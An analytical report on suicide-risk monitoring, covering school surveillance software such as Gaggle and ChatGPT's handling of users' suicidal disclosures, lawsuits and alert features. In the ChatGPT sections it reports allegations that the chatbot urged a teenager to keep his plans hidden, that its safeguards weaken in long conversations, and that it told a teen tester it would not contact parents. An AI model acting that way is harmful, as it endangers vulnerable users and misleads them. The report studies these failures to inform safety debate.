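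Gaggle also cites a survey in which school staff credited monitoring products with preventing a median of one suicide for every 200 pupils over two years. That equals 250 prevented suicides per 100,000 pupils a year, nearly 17 times the rate in the example. Staff were probably counting every pupil who got help after a serious alert.

The best available comparison is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which used county data from 2018 to 2022 to compare 65 counties where schools kept using Beacon with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for population and region.

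Beacon seems unlikely to have caused all of that difference. If follow-up calls reduced deaths by 17%, as Ross and colleagues assumed, they could not produce a fall of 26.4% even if the software found every young person at risk and a clinician called them all. Cognitive behavioural therapy, at 53%, could produce that fall only if the software found half of the young people who would otherwise die and all those it found received therapy. But many of those at risk would have left school or be using their own phones.

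Other differences between the counties could explain much of the gap. Districts that buy Beacon may also hire more counsellors or take suicide prevention more seriously. Limiting the group to sustained users could also make Beacon look more effective than it is if districts dropped it after it seemed to fail. The researchers say the study provides limited evidence of causation, and GoGuardian acknowledges that they drew no causal conclusion.

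The Neosho district had averaged two pupil suicides a year before it adopted Beacon in 2020, and by 2025 it had gone four years without one. Clements does not give the software full credit, because the community had already begun teaching pupils coping skills and telling them where to find help. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the fall, since districts are most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad period.

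A better study would introduce the software to a district's schools in random order, as researchers did with suicide care at clinics in Washington State. Suicides are too rare to use as the outcome in such a trial, but it could measure suicide attempts, hospital visits and how many pupils start treatment. RAND's researchers found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and there still appears to be no trial of this kind.

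### Exposure, discipline and arrest

Some alerts reveal things pupils had good reason to keep private. When the Seattle Times and AP reporters requested records from Vancouver, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, because Gaggle's screenshots had no password. At least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender or about their gender identity, and the alerts may have revealed this to school officials. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but says the links must stay open until then so emergency contacts can respond quickly from their phones.

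In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert from the monitoring software Gaggle had outed an LGBTQ pupil to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. Most of its staff had found the software helpful, but the board decided the benefit did not justify the risk of outing pupils or damaging their trust in adults. Gaggle said the same year that it would no longer flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian". This prevents alerts based on those words alone, but an alert about suicidal thoughts may still out a pupil who mentions being gay in the same paragraph.

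In the CDT's 2024 survey, 18% of LGBTQ pupils said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The share who were outed themselves is probably much smaller, since many pupils may know the same person. The survey is better evidence that monitoring burdens LGBTQ pupils more than others, because it asked both groups the same question. Among LGBTQ pupils, 55% said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble after a flag, compared with 41% of other pupils.

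Schools that buy monitoring software to protect pupils' welfare can easily end up using it for discipline, because it looks for both self-harm and misconduct and often alerts the same administrator to both. One teacher told RAND researchers that a school had suspended a pupil with mental health difficulties instead of arranging counselling.

The consequences can be worse when a flag concerns violence. In Tennessee in 2023, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which she had made after friends teased her about her tan. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to police, so the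 school had little room to consider what it knew about her.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". Lightspeed says its software helps schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". Both companies are right that schools decide how to respond, but the companies could send mental health alerts only to counsellors and make schools agree not to discipline pupils for what they write about their own distress.

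In Polk County, 72 of nearly 500 alerts over four years, or about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation under Florida's Baker Act. That rate is hard to interpret because the school safety programme may have received only the most serious alerts, and some of the hospitalisations may have saved lives. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic. The district has enough cases that it could find out how the pupils fared.

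### Pupils who stop confiding

Pupils who know that software monitors their writing may stop writing about distress. In Owasso, Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. She said she was "too scared to be curious". At Lawrence High School, pupils ask one another whether an essay or email will "get Gaggled". A Vancouver counsellor who values the alerts said pupils find ways around the software once they know it is flagging them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, warned that pupils might hesitate to search for help they need.

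The damage can extend to conversations with adults. The Budget (2024), the pupils' newspaper at Lawrence High School, quoted its adviser, Barbara Tholen, as saying that pupils now saw administrators "as spies" rather than trusted adults. In Durham, a teacher promised a pupil confidentiality for an assignment about mental health without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to what the pupil had written.

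Suppose that each year 100 pupils in a district would tell an adult about suicidal thoughts, and monitoring software identifies another 20 who would have told nobody. If one in five of the first group keeps quiet because of the monitoring, the school knows about no more pupils than before, and 20 voluntary conversations have been replaced by 20 that the pupils did not choose. Nobody has measured whether the software identifies more pupils than it deters from telling an adult. An inexpensive first step would be to survey pupils before and after a school adopts the software, asking whom they would tell.

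Some pupils use the monitoring to ask for help. A middle school pupil near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them through Gaggle. This worked because the pupil knew about the software and trusted the staff member, which is a good reason to tell pupils exactly who sees an alert.

Gaggle can also stop a pupil's message from reaching the adult they have chosen to tell. Lawrence told Budington that Gaggle temporarily blocks the items it flags. *In loco parentis, or just plain loco* (Kansas Press Association, 2025) reports that Torkzaban once emailed a teacher about her mental health, and that a lawsuit against the district alleges he never received the email because Gaggle had seized it. She was not in crisis, but a pupil who was could take a teacher's silence as rejection. Software should always deliver such a message, even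 if it also alerts someone else.

### Too few people to respond

Alerts add to the work of counsellors who are already busy. Neosho's current director of counselling told The New York Times that they took up about a quarter of his hours and a third of other counsellors' time. Another product, Bark, has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 in a Missouri district with about 400 pupils. That is at least 500 per pupil, far more than anyone could examine properly.

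Vancouver pays Gaggle about $109,000 a year, roughly the cost of one more counsellor. Evaluating each of Vancouver's 2,200 flagged pupils once would cost about $167,000 more, at Ross and colleagues' price of $76 an evaluation. Although an extra counsellor couldn't read what 22,000 pupils write, they could talk to many of the pupils whom teachers and friends are already worried about.

Pupils may also need more help than a school can provide. In a survey reported by RAND, about 40% of principals said it was hard to get appropriate care for pupils who screened positive for depression or anxiety. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on RAND's study of monitoring software, told Seattle Times and AP reporters that without enough counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention". A district should therefore count its available counselling hours before it chooses an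 alert threshold, and fill gaps in counselling before it buys software.

In Lawrence, the school district's mental health staff began receiving alerts before they had been trained to handle them. State law also requires a parent's consent before a school carries out a mental health evaluation, which limited what staff could do until they had reached the family.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025. They allege that scanning everyone's work without suspicion violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press. The district says its searches were justified, consensual or carried out in emergencies, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. Some of the plaintiffs were journalists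 on The Budget, whom the district had agreed to exempt from monitoring. They allege that it never honoured the exemption.

In autumn 2025 the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change, then argued that the switch should end the case. Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed in April 2026, because the district was still monitoring pupils in the same way. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that she let the constitutional claims against the district continue but dismissed graduates' claims because the district no longer monitored them.

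The pupils have won their dispute over public records. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Vratil ordered the district to release documents about the switch, found that it had not acted in good faith when it delayed their release, and made it pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

### Duty without consent

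Patterson argues that a school is responsible for what happens on its own computers, and that it would be liable if it missed a threat. He told reporters that pupils who want open expression can't have it there. Schools have a duty to look after children, so they have a stronger reason than a social media company to act on a warning. But that duty also covers the children they flag wrongly, and fear of blame mostly pushes staff towards monitoring and reporting. A counsellor in the Connecticut case said she could not have forgiven herself if she had not called the police and the girl had harmed herself. Neosho's counselling director finds it hard to switch the software off even in summer, because somebody might die.

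Schools are likely to set the threshold for intrusive responses too low, because staff feel the full consequences of a missed case while a false positive mostly harms the pupil. A written policy on which evidence justifies calling the police would protect staff from blame and pupils from unnecessary police visits.

Consent does little to correct this. Parents in Neosho agree to monitoring when they sign the form that lets their child use a school laptop, and the school police chief says many are surprised to learn that a night-time visit is possible. In Owasso, Tim Reiland asked if his daughter could use her own computer instead, and the district refused. In the CDT's survey, 42% of parents said they would like to opt their child out of AI used for school safety. Pupils can keep private writing off the school's system by using a computer at home, if their family can afford one.

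A school's best safeguard is that its staff can use what they know about a child before telling anyone else. Vancouver's counsellor contacts parents immediately in only about half of cases. The technology consultant for the Missouri district that uses Bark doubts that parents should see every alert, because parents are sometimes "the biggest part of the issue". A counsellor who gets an alert during the day can ask the pupil what they meant and whom they would like to involve. If there is no immediate danger, that conversation should come before a call home.

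## Disclosures to ChatGPT that reached nobody

In early 2025, ChatGPT had nobody to alert when a user wrote about suicide, unlike a school that buys monitoring software and decides who will get the alerts. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst, each confided in the chatbot for months. Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, and Raine died by suicide in April. ChatGPT had suggested crisis services to both, but nobody else appears to have read the conversations until after their deaths. Many things contribute to a suicide, and neither case establishes what part the chatbot played.

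### What the software recorded about Adam Raine

Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, in August 2025. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that they amended the suit that October to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before he died. The figures below come from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, and have not been tested at trial. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software estimated the probability that each message and image contained self-harm content.

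| What the complaint alleges | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm, September 2024 to 11 April 2025 | 377 |
| Of these, scored above 50% | 181 |
| Of these, scored above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages a week in December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged messages a week by April 2025 | over 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last image he uploaded | 0% |

If the scores were accurate probabilities, at least 100 of the 181 messages scored above 50% were about self-harm. The totals also suggest that the rise came early. A steady climb from two or three flags a week to 20 would have produced only about 210 flags between the start of December and 11 April. The actual total was 377, so the weekly count must have reached 20 well before April or risen far above 20, unless many of the flags came before December.

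According to the complaint, the system never stopped a conversation in response to these scores, although OpenAI could have done so or sent the messages to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that summer, is consistent with this, since it describes human review only for users who were planning to harm others.

It is uncertain when the scores were produced. The complaint presents them as a record made at the time, but it attributes the 0% to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the lawyers ran the messages through that tool later, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, not necessarily what it had on file.

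The lawyers also fault OpenAI for instructing the model, from May 2024, to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". This criticism is weaker than the one about the lack of any alert, because ending a chat can leave a suicidal person alone, as Saltz and Leibowicz warned. A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request and keep talking, and the company can alert a person whether or not the chat continues.

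### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy, denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Raine to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he used it. The complaint quotes him saying his suicidal thoughts began at about age 11. According to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly asked people for help and they had ignored him, but this doesn't establish what anyone around him knew.

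The company also blamed misuse. According to an account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company's terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Whatever its legal merit, the misuse argument is a poor reason for having no alert, because people who ask for such advice are the ones a safeguard is meant to protect.

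Both sides' numbers could be correct. The Oman Observer also reports that Raine saw helpline messages "again and again". A hundred referrals against 377 flags would be roughly one for every four, but the count doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote in between. The complaint alleges that when Raine wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and try to stop him, the chatbot urged him to keep them hidden. If that is accurate, one such reply could outweigh many helpline numbers, and VERA-MH, which scores a chatbot on its worst behaviour, would mark ChatGPT down for it.

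The hundred referrals also suggest that repeating the same suggestion isn't enough for a person who has received it dozens of times and is still writing about suicide. A system could count its unsuccessful referrals and use them as a reason to try something else.

Outsiders can't easily check either account. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update that December, it noted that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

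In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's coordination order (2026) lists the Raines' suit. By July, lawyers were telling the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits on 1 December.

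### Adding up the scores

Software that scores each message separately can't detect escalation, because escalation is a change from one message to the next. The 0% score is the clearest example. An image that looks unremarkable by itself can mean something very different after months of messages about suicide, and the software has to keep information from those earlier messages to take them into account.

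How it does so matters a great deal. Consider two invented users over one week, and assume that all their other messages score zero.

| | User A: one message at 95%, out of 50 | User B: twenty messages at 45%, out of 2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95% | 45% |
| Average score | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Sum of scores | 0.95 | 9 |

User A may have pasted in a song lyric. An alert threshold of 90% on single messages would flag A but not B. Averaging across messages would also rank A higher, because B's harmless messages lower B's average, while summing would rank B first.

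Heavy use may have diluted the flagged messages in Raine's case. Edelson PC alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. At that volume, 20 flagged messages a week would be about 1% of the total. His use seems to have grown about as fast as the number of flags, which rose steeply, so the share of messages flagged may hardly have changed.

A simple sum picks out anyone who writes a lot about the subject, including novelists and nursing students. Comparing each user with their own past helps. If a user normally has 2.5 flags a week and the flags occur independently, a week with eight or more will happen by chance about once in 240 weeks. The alleged figure for April is far above eight. Real flags cluster, since one bad evening can produce ten, so chance alarms would be more common than this. A company would therefore have to set the threshold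 using its own data. It would also need a separate rule for someone who states a plan in their first message and has no past to compare with.

The total must be kept for the whole account, because a total for a single chat returns to zero whenever the user opens a new one. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. But ChatGPT's memory feature already carried other information between chats, and the complaint says it had stored Raine's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline".

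A running total reduces the user's privacy somewhat, because it amounts to a health record that they may not know exists. The UK regulator's case against Samaritans Radar was based partly on the count of flags that Samaritans had stored. Letting old scores fade over a few weeks would limit the intrusion and keep years-old writing from counting against someone, as it did against the pupil in Lawrence.

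Even a perfectly accurate total has no effect unless someone receives it or it changes what the chatbot does. OpenAI had improved its detection, and according to the lawyers, its documentation advertised up to 99.8% accuracy for self-harm content, but the missing step was acting on what had been detected.

Having a person receive every flag would take a large staff, but it is possible. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. Giving each of them a 15-minute clinical evaluation would take about 8,400 full-time clinicians. If reviewers spent one minute on each person, as Cerebral's specialists did on each post, it would take about 560 reviewers, plus more for the false positives. Clinicians could then use combined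 scores to decide which of those users to contact first.

### Why long conversations are harder

When no human gets an alert, the chatbot's reply is the only protection left. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that this protection can weaken in long conversations, as "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, a chatbot correctly suggests a helpline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that its training should have prevented. The company also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked.

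These two failures are worse together. At Ash, the chatbot's own replies made up for most of what the classifier missed, but that kind of backup works only if the chatbot stays reliable. If the chatbot becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer, the backup is weakest for heavy users, who also send the most messages for a classifier to misclassify.

Long use would be a problem even if safeguards did not weaken. Suppose a chatbot responds well to 99 of every 100 messages about self-harm. Over 377 such messages, it would respond badly about four times, and the chance of no bad replies would be only about 2%. This chatbot would get excellent scores on company tests based on single questions. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health but gives no results. The company should have been running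 such tests already.

### Sophie Rottenberg and her therapist

By autumn 2024 Rottenberg had left her job, spent a summer travelling and begun looking for work. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg complained of anxiety and poor sleep, which her parents put down to the job search. Around Thanksgiving she first used the word depression. She was seeing a therapist who, according to Reiley, "had no idea that she was suicidal", and her parents and best friend didn't know either.

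Months after her death, that friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been playing a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her parents decided not to sue, and Reiley has campaigned for the industry to change.

A human therapist who heard the same words would have had to act. They would have been expected to ask about her intent and plans, work out a safety plan, and see her again soon. Clinicians regularly hear about suicidal thoughts and usually keep them confidential, but if the danger had seemed imminent, the therapist could have told someone without her agreement. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human trained to assess the risk and get them to care. On this view,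 a product that acts as a therapist should take on at least some of a therapist's obligations.

Rottenberg did not tell her therapist what she told ChatGPT. She may have been open with ChatGPT because it would not pass on what she wrote. Nobody knows whether this was her reason, but about a fifth of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed gave a similar one. If ChatGPT had warned her that it might alert someone, those 1,800 pages might never have existed, leaving an alert system nothing to detect.

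The strength of this reply depends on how much, if at all, the conversations were helping her. Suppose that alerts would cause 40 of every 100 suicidal users to stop confiding in the chatbot. The alerts would still do more good than harm if they helped each of the remaining 60 more than two-thirds as much as talking had helped each of the 40. That standard is demanding if talking to the chatbot protects people, but almost any useful alert would meet it if talking does little for them. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If she is right, being more guarded with ChatGPT might have led Rottenberg to talk to somebody else, but it might equally have left her with nobody to talk to.

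The reply is weaker for Raine. He was a child, and parents have a claim to know when their child is in danger, which nobody has for an adult of 29. The complaint also describes him as wanting someone to notice, although only the full transcripts could show how consistently he wanted this. For adults, the best compromise is to let them choose a contact while they are well. OpenAI announced a feature for this in February 2026. Rottenberg might have declined to name anyone, but even then the chatbot could have asked her, more than once, whether it could help her tell her therapist.

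### What an alert might have changed

Nobody can know whether an alert would have prevented either death. Someone would have had to see it in time, take it seriously and know what to do. Raine or Rottenberg would have had to accept help, and the help would have had to work. The trials of outreach give no reason to assume that all of these steps would have succeeded. But an alert would have given a parent, friend or therapist information they say they lacked and a chance to ask about it.

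Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. According to the complaint, the pattern in Raine's flags was "unmistakable", but lawyers and reporters have studied these conversations because two people died. Many other users may have shown a similar rise in flags and survived, with or without anyone's help. OpenAI could count the accounts with such a rise to establish how many people an alert rule would affect. Following up with those who agreed to take part would begin to show how many were in danger.

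## ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

ChatGPT now has two features that can alert someone else when a user may be suicidal. Neither existed when Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg were confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI launched alerts for the parents of teenagers in September 2025. In May 2026 it added Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify. People have to sign up for each feature in advance, and neither alerts a professional. When testers talked explicitly about suicide and self-harm on new teen accounts in 2026, no parent account received an alert.

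### More flags than anyone can read

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of about 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If trained reviewers spent five minutes on each person, they would need 100,000 hours a week, the full working time of 2,500 people. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports in its product test *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users. At the same rate, the reviews would now take 125,000 hours a week.

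Reviewers would also have to read the false positives. Software with a specificity of 99.5% would wrongly flag about 4 million of the 800 million users each week, more than three times the number who showed explicit signs. OpenAI therefore has to alert people about far fewer conversations than its software can flag.

Requiring people to sign up is one way to do this. If 1% of users had a trusted contact and were as likely as anyone else to show these signs, about 12,000 of them would do so each week. Reviewing their conversations would take 1,000 hours a week, which would require 25 full-time reviewers, with about six on duty at any time. OpenAI describes its review team as small. A spokesperson said that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

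Limiting alerts to users who have signed up keeps the workload manageable, but whether someone has signed up has little to do with how much danger they are in. An adult who describes a plan for self-harm but has not named a trusted contact gets only the chatbot's reply and any crisis resources it offers.

### From a flag to a notice

To get alerts, a parent must link their account to their teenager's. Either can send the invitation, and alerts are on by default once the other accepts. If OpenAI's software flags a conversation, trained reviewers decide whether it shows a serious concern about self-harm. If they think it does, the parent gets an email, text message or push notification. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the notice briefly describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation, and support staff can't supply a transcript.

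OpenAI has widened these alerts twice. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it had banned a linked teenager's account over violent activity. In August it added alerts about eating disorders, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT for Teens is a set of stricter settings that turn on automatically if a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or the software estimates that they are under 18.

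Trusted Contact lets an adult name one other adult in ChatGPT's settings, who then has a week to accept. If the software later detects a possible serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that it aims to complete this review in under an hour.

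| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use them | Teenagers and one linked parent or guardian | Adults with personal accounts |
| What can lead to an alert | Self-harm, a possible eating disorder, or a ban over violence | Suicide |
| Warning to the user before review | None in OpenAI's guide | Yes |
| What the recipient learns | The type of concern | That suicide came up in a worrying way |
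| How to leave | Either can unlink, and the parent is told if the teenager does | Either can leave at any time |

The warning gives users some control. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT will not send a conversation for human review under this feature unless it has warned the user. A novelist who gets the warning can explain that the scene is fiction, and someone in danger can call their contact before the company does. But the warning also gives a person who doesn't want help time to stop writing or remove the contact. For adults, that is probably an acceptable drawback, because they chose the arrangement and could have ended it at any time.

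ChatGPT told a tester from the Youth AI Safety Institute that it wouldn't contact parents, even though the tester was using an account registered to a 16-year-old with parental alerts turned on. A teenager who believed this, and whose parent then received an alert, would have good reason to feel deceived and might be slower to confide in anyone. ChatGPT should tell users on linked accounts that a parent may hear about serious danger.

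OpenAI aims to finish its review within an hour, which is slow compared with services that send flagged messages to their own staff. Cerebral's specialists typically dealt with a crisis message within 8 to 13 minutes. After OpenAI's review, the parent or friend still has to see the notice and reach the person.

### Friends instead of clinicians

Neither alert goes to a doctor, a counsellor or a crisis line, so the parent or trusted contact who receives it has to connect the user with professional help. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to listen, to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and to offer to call a helpline or a mental health professional together, which is in effect a warm handoff. It also advises them to call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

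OpenAI justifies this choice by arguing that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. A friend can come over, stay the night and check in again the next day. Some people at risk also want this. Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, told NPR that people in its support groups had asked to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

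Alerting professionals could also drive away users who turn to AI because they are afraid to tell a professional. The clinician would be calling a stranger, perhaps in another country, and Sona's clinicians found that many such calls go unanswered. Users may be more likely to answer a call from a friend.

The main argument against the choice is that a friend isn't trained to judge how urgent the danger is, and the notice gives them almost no information to judge it by. Some people also have nobody to name or can't bring themselves to name someone. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. She added that a chatbot can't reproduce how a trained clinician helps someone choose a contact.

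A parent may be contributing to a teenager's distress. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, one character was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and the tester playing her wrote that he would become violent if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting the father could have endangered a real child in that position. A reviewer who reads such a message needs someone else to contact, but OpenAI's system allows only one linked parent or guardian.

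No trial appears to have tested whether alerting a friend or parent prevents self-harm. Until one does, OpenAI could reduce the risk of relying on a single untrained person by letting users name a second contact, such as a therapist or school counsellor. It could also offer to connect users to a crisis counsellor during the conversation, which would not require telling anyone they know.

### Four alerts in weeks of testing

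Between July and September 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested what triggers a parental alert. It created more than a dozen free teen accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account. Testers played four characters: the 14-year-old, who was suicidal, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and two older teenagers with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but none triggered an alert.

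The institute used two other linked accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, to try a broader set of mental health prompts over several weeks. It did receive four alerts from these accounts, three about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating.

| | Account used before ChatGPT for Teens | Account used afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for crisis resources | 541 | 251 |
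| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| When they arrived | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

These figures are not detection rates, since no parent would want 251 separate alerts. But after each of the later two alerts, testers kept writing about the same dangers and ChatGPT did not send another. Neither of those two alerts gave the time of the conversation. If an alert arrives three days late, as one of the earlier ones did, a parent needs to know when the crisis happened. Adding a date and time would not reveal anything the teenager wrote.

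The institute concluded that the alerts seem to depend on how much an account has discussed these topics over time, not on how serious any one conversation is. If so, the alerts could miss a teenager who first mentions suicide after a year of using ChatGPT only for homework. A single explicit disclosure should be enough to send a conversation to a reviewer, whatever the account's history.

### The dispute over linking time

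OpenAI disputes the result. When the institute showed it a draft, the company replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before ChatGPT can send an alert. It then told reporters that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said that several accounts had passed the activation period "and still provided no notifications" (NPR, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

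Both explanations fit most of the evidence, because the two accounts that produced alerts had longer histories and had been linked for longer. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can show which explanation is right, and the institute hasn't published how many there were. If there were 13, getting no alerts would be strong evidence of a problem, since even a system that alerted parents after 20% of such conversations would send none only about once in 18 tests. If there were only five, the evidence would be weaker, since a system that alerted parents 45% of the time would send none about once in 20 tests. A fairer test would link new accounts, wait a day, and then run the same conversations.

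Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a serious weakness. Parents may well link accounts on the day they become worried, and they would get no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI added the requirement to its help page only after the institute's test, so earlier users had little chance of knowing about it.

ABC News points out that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. The Youth AI Safety Institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that funders have no say over its results. Such a conflict of interest would be more likely to soften the assessment than to produce its call for OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer.

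OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute with its own records. It published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on the same day as the institute's findings. The figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover time spent and breaks, but not alerts. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without stopping, and teenagers took a break or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder. It would be more useful to know how many teenagers have a linked parent, how many alerts OpenAI sends, how long they take to arrive, and what parents found when they checked.

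### Referrals that ChatGPT missed

The institute also examined ChatGPT's replies. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that replies to 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. Testers ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that included | Before | After |
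|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT therefore missed more than a quarter of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted. It did better on prompts about suicide and self-harm, giving a resource 88% of the time in both periods. Only 6% of the later replies failed to mention a trusted adult, so at least three-quarters of the replies without a resource still encouraged the teenager to talk to one. That is a good first step for many 13-year-olds, but in an urgent case they also need a number to call.

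The loss of follow-up questions may matter more. Before the launch, virtually every reply to these prompts contained at least one question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. Without the answers, the chatbot has less information when it chooses a response, and so do any reviewers who later read the conversation.

ChatGPT also offered crisis resources unnecessarily. The psychiatrists thought that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. By contrast, when depression prompts did call for a resource, 63% of its earlier replies included a hotline, but only 3% of its later ones did. Changing one threshold for all topics can't correct both errors.

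*ChatGPT poses "unacceptable risk" to teens, third-party testing shows* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that, in its own, larger data, the number of hotline resources displayed to users under 18 rose over the same period. Both findings could be true, since the total would rise if ChatGPT showed hotlines in more conversations that didn't call for them. The institute's comparison is also limited because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences.

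### A feature that users have to find

Trusted Contact can't help people who don't know about it. NPR's Rhitu Chatterjee already used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague then created a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When they asked the chatbot about it by voice, it first suggested they were thinking of another app.

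OpenAI told NPR that the trusted contact feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations. When a user types something that suggests suicidal thoughts and serious distress, ChatGPT may suggest setting it up. That is a bad time to start, because the contact has up to a week to accept, and ChatGPT can't notify them until they do. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. OpenAI could do so when people create an account, much as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

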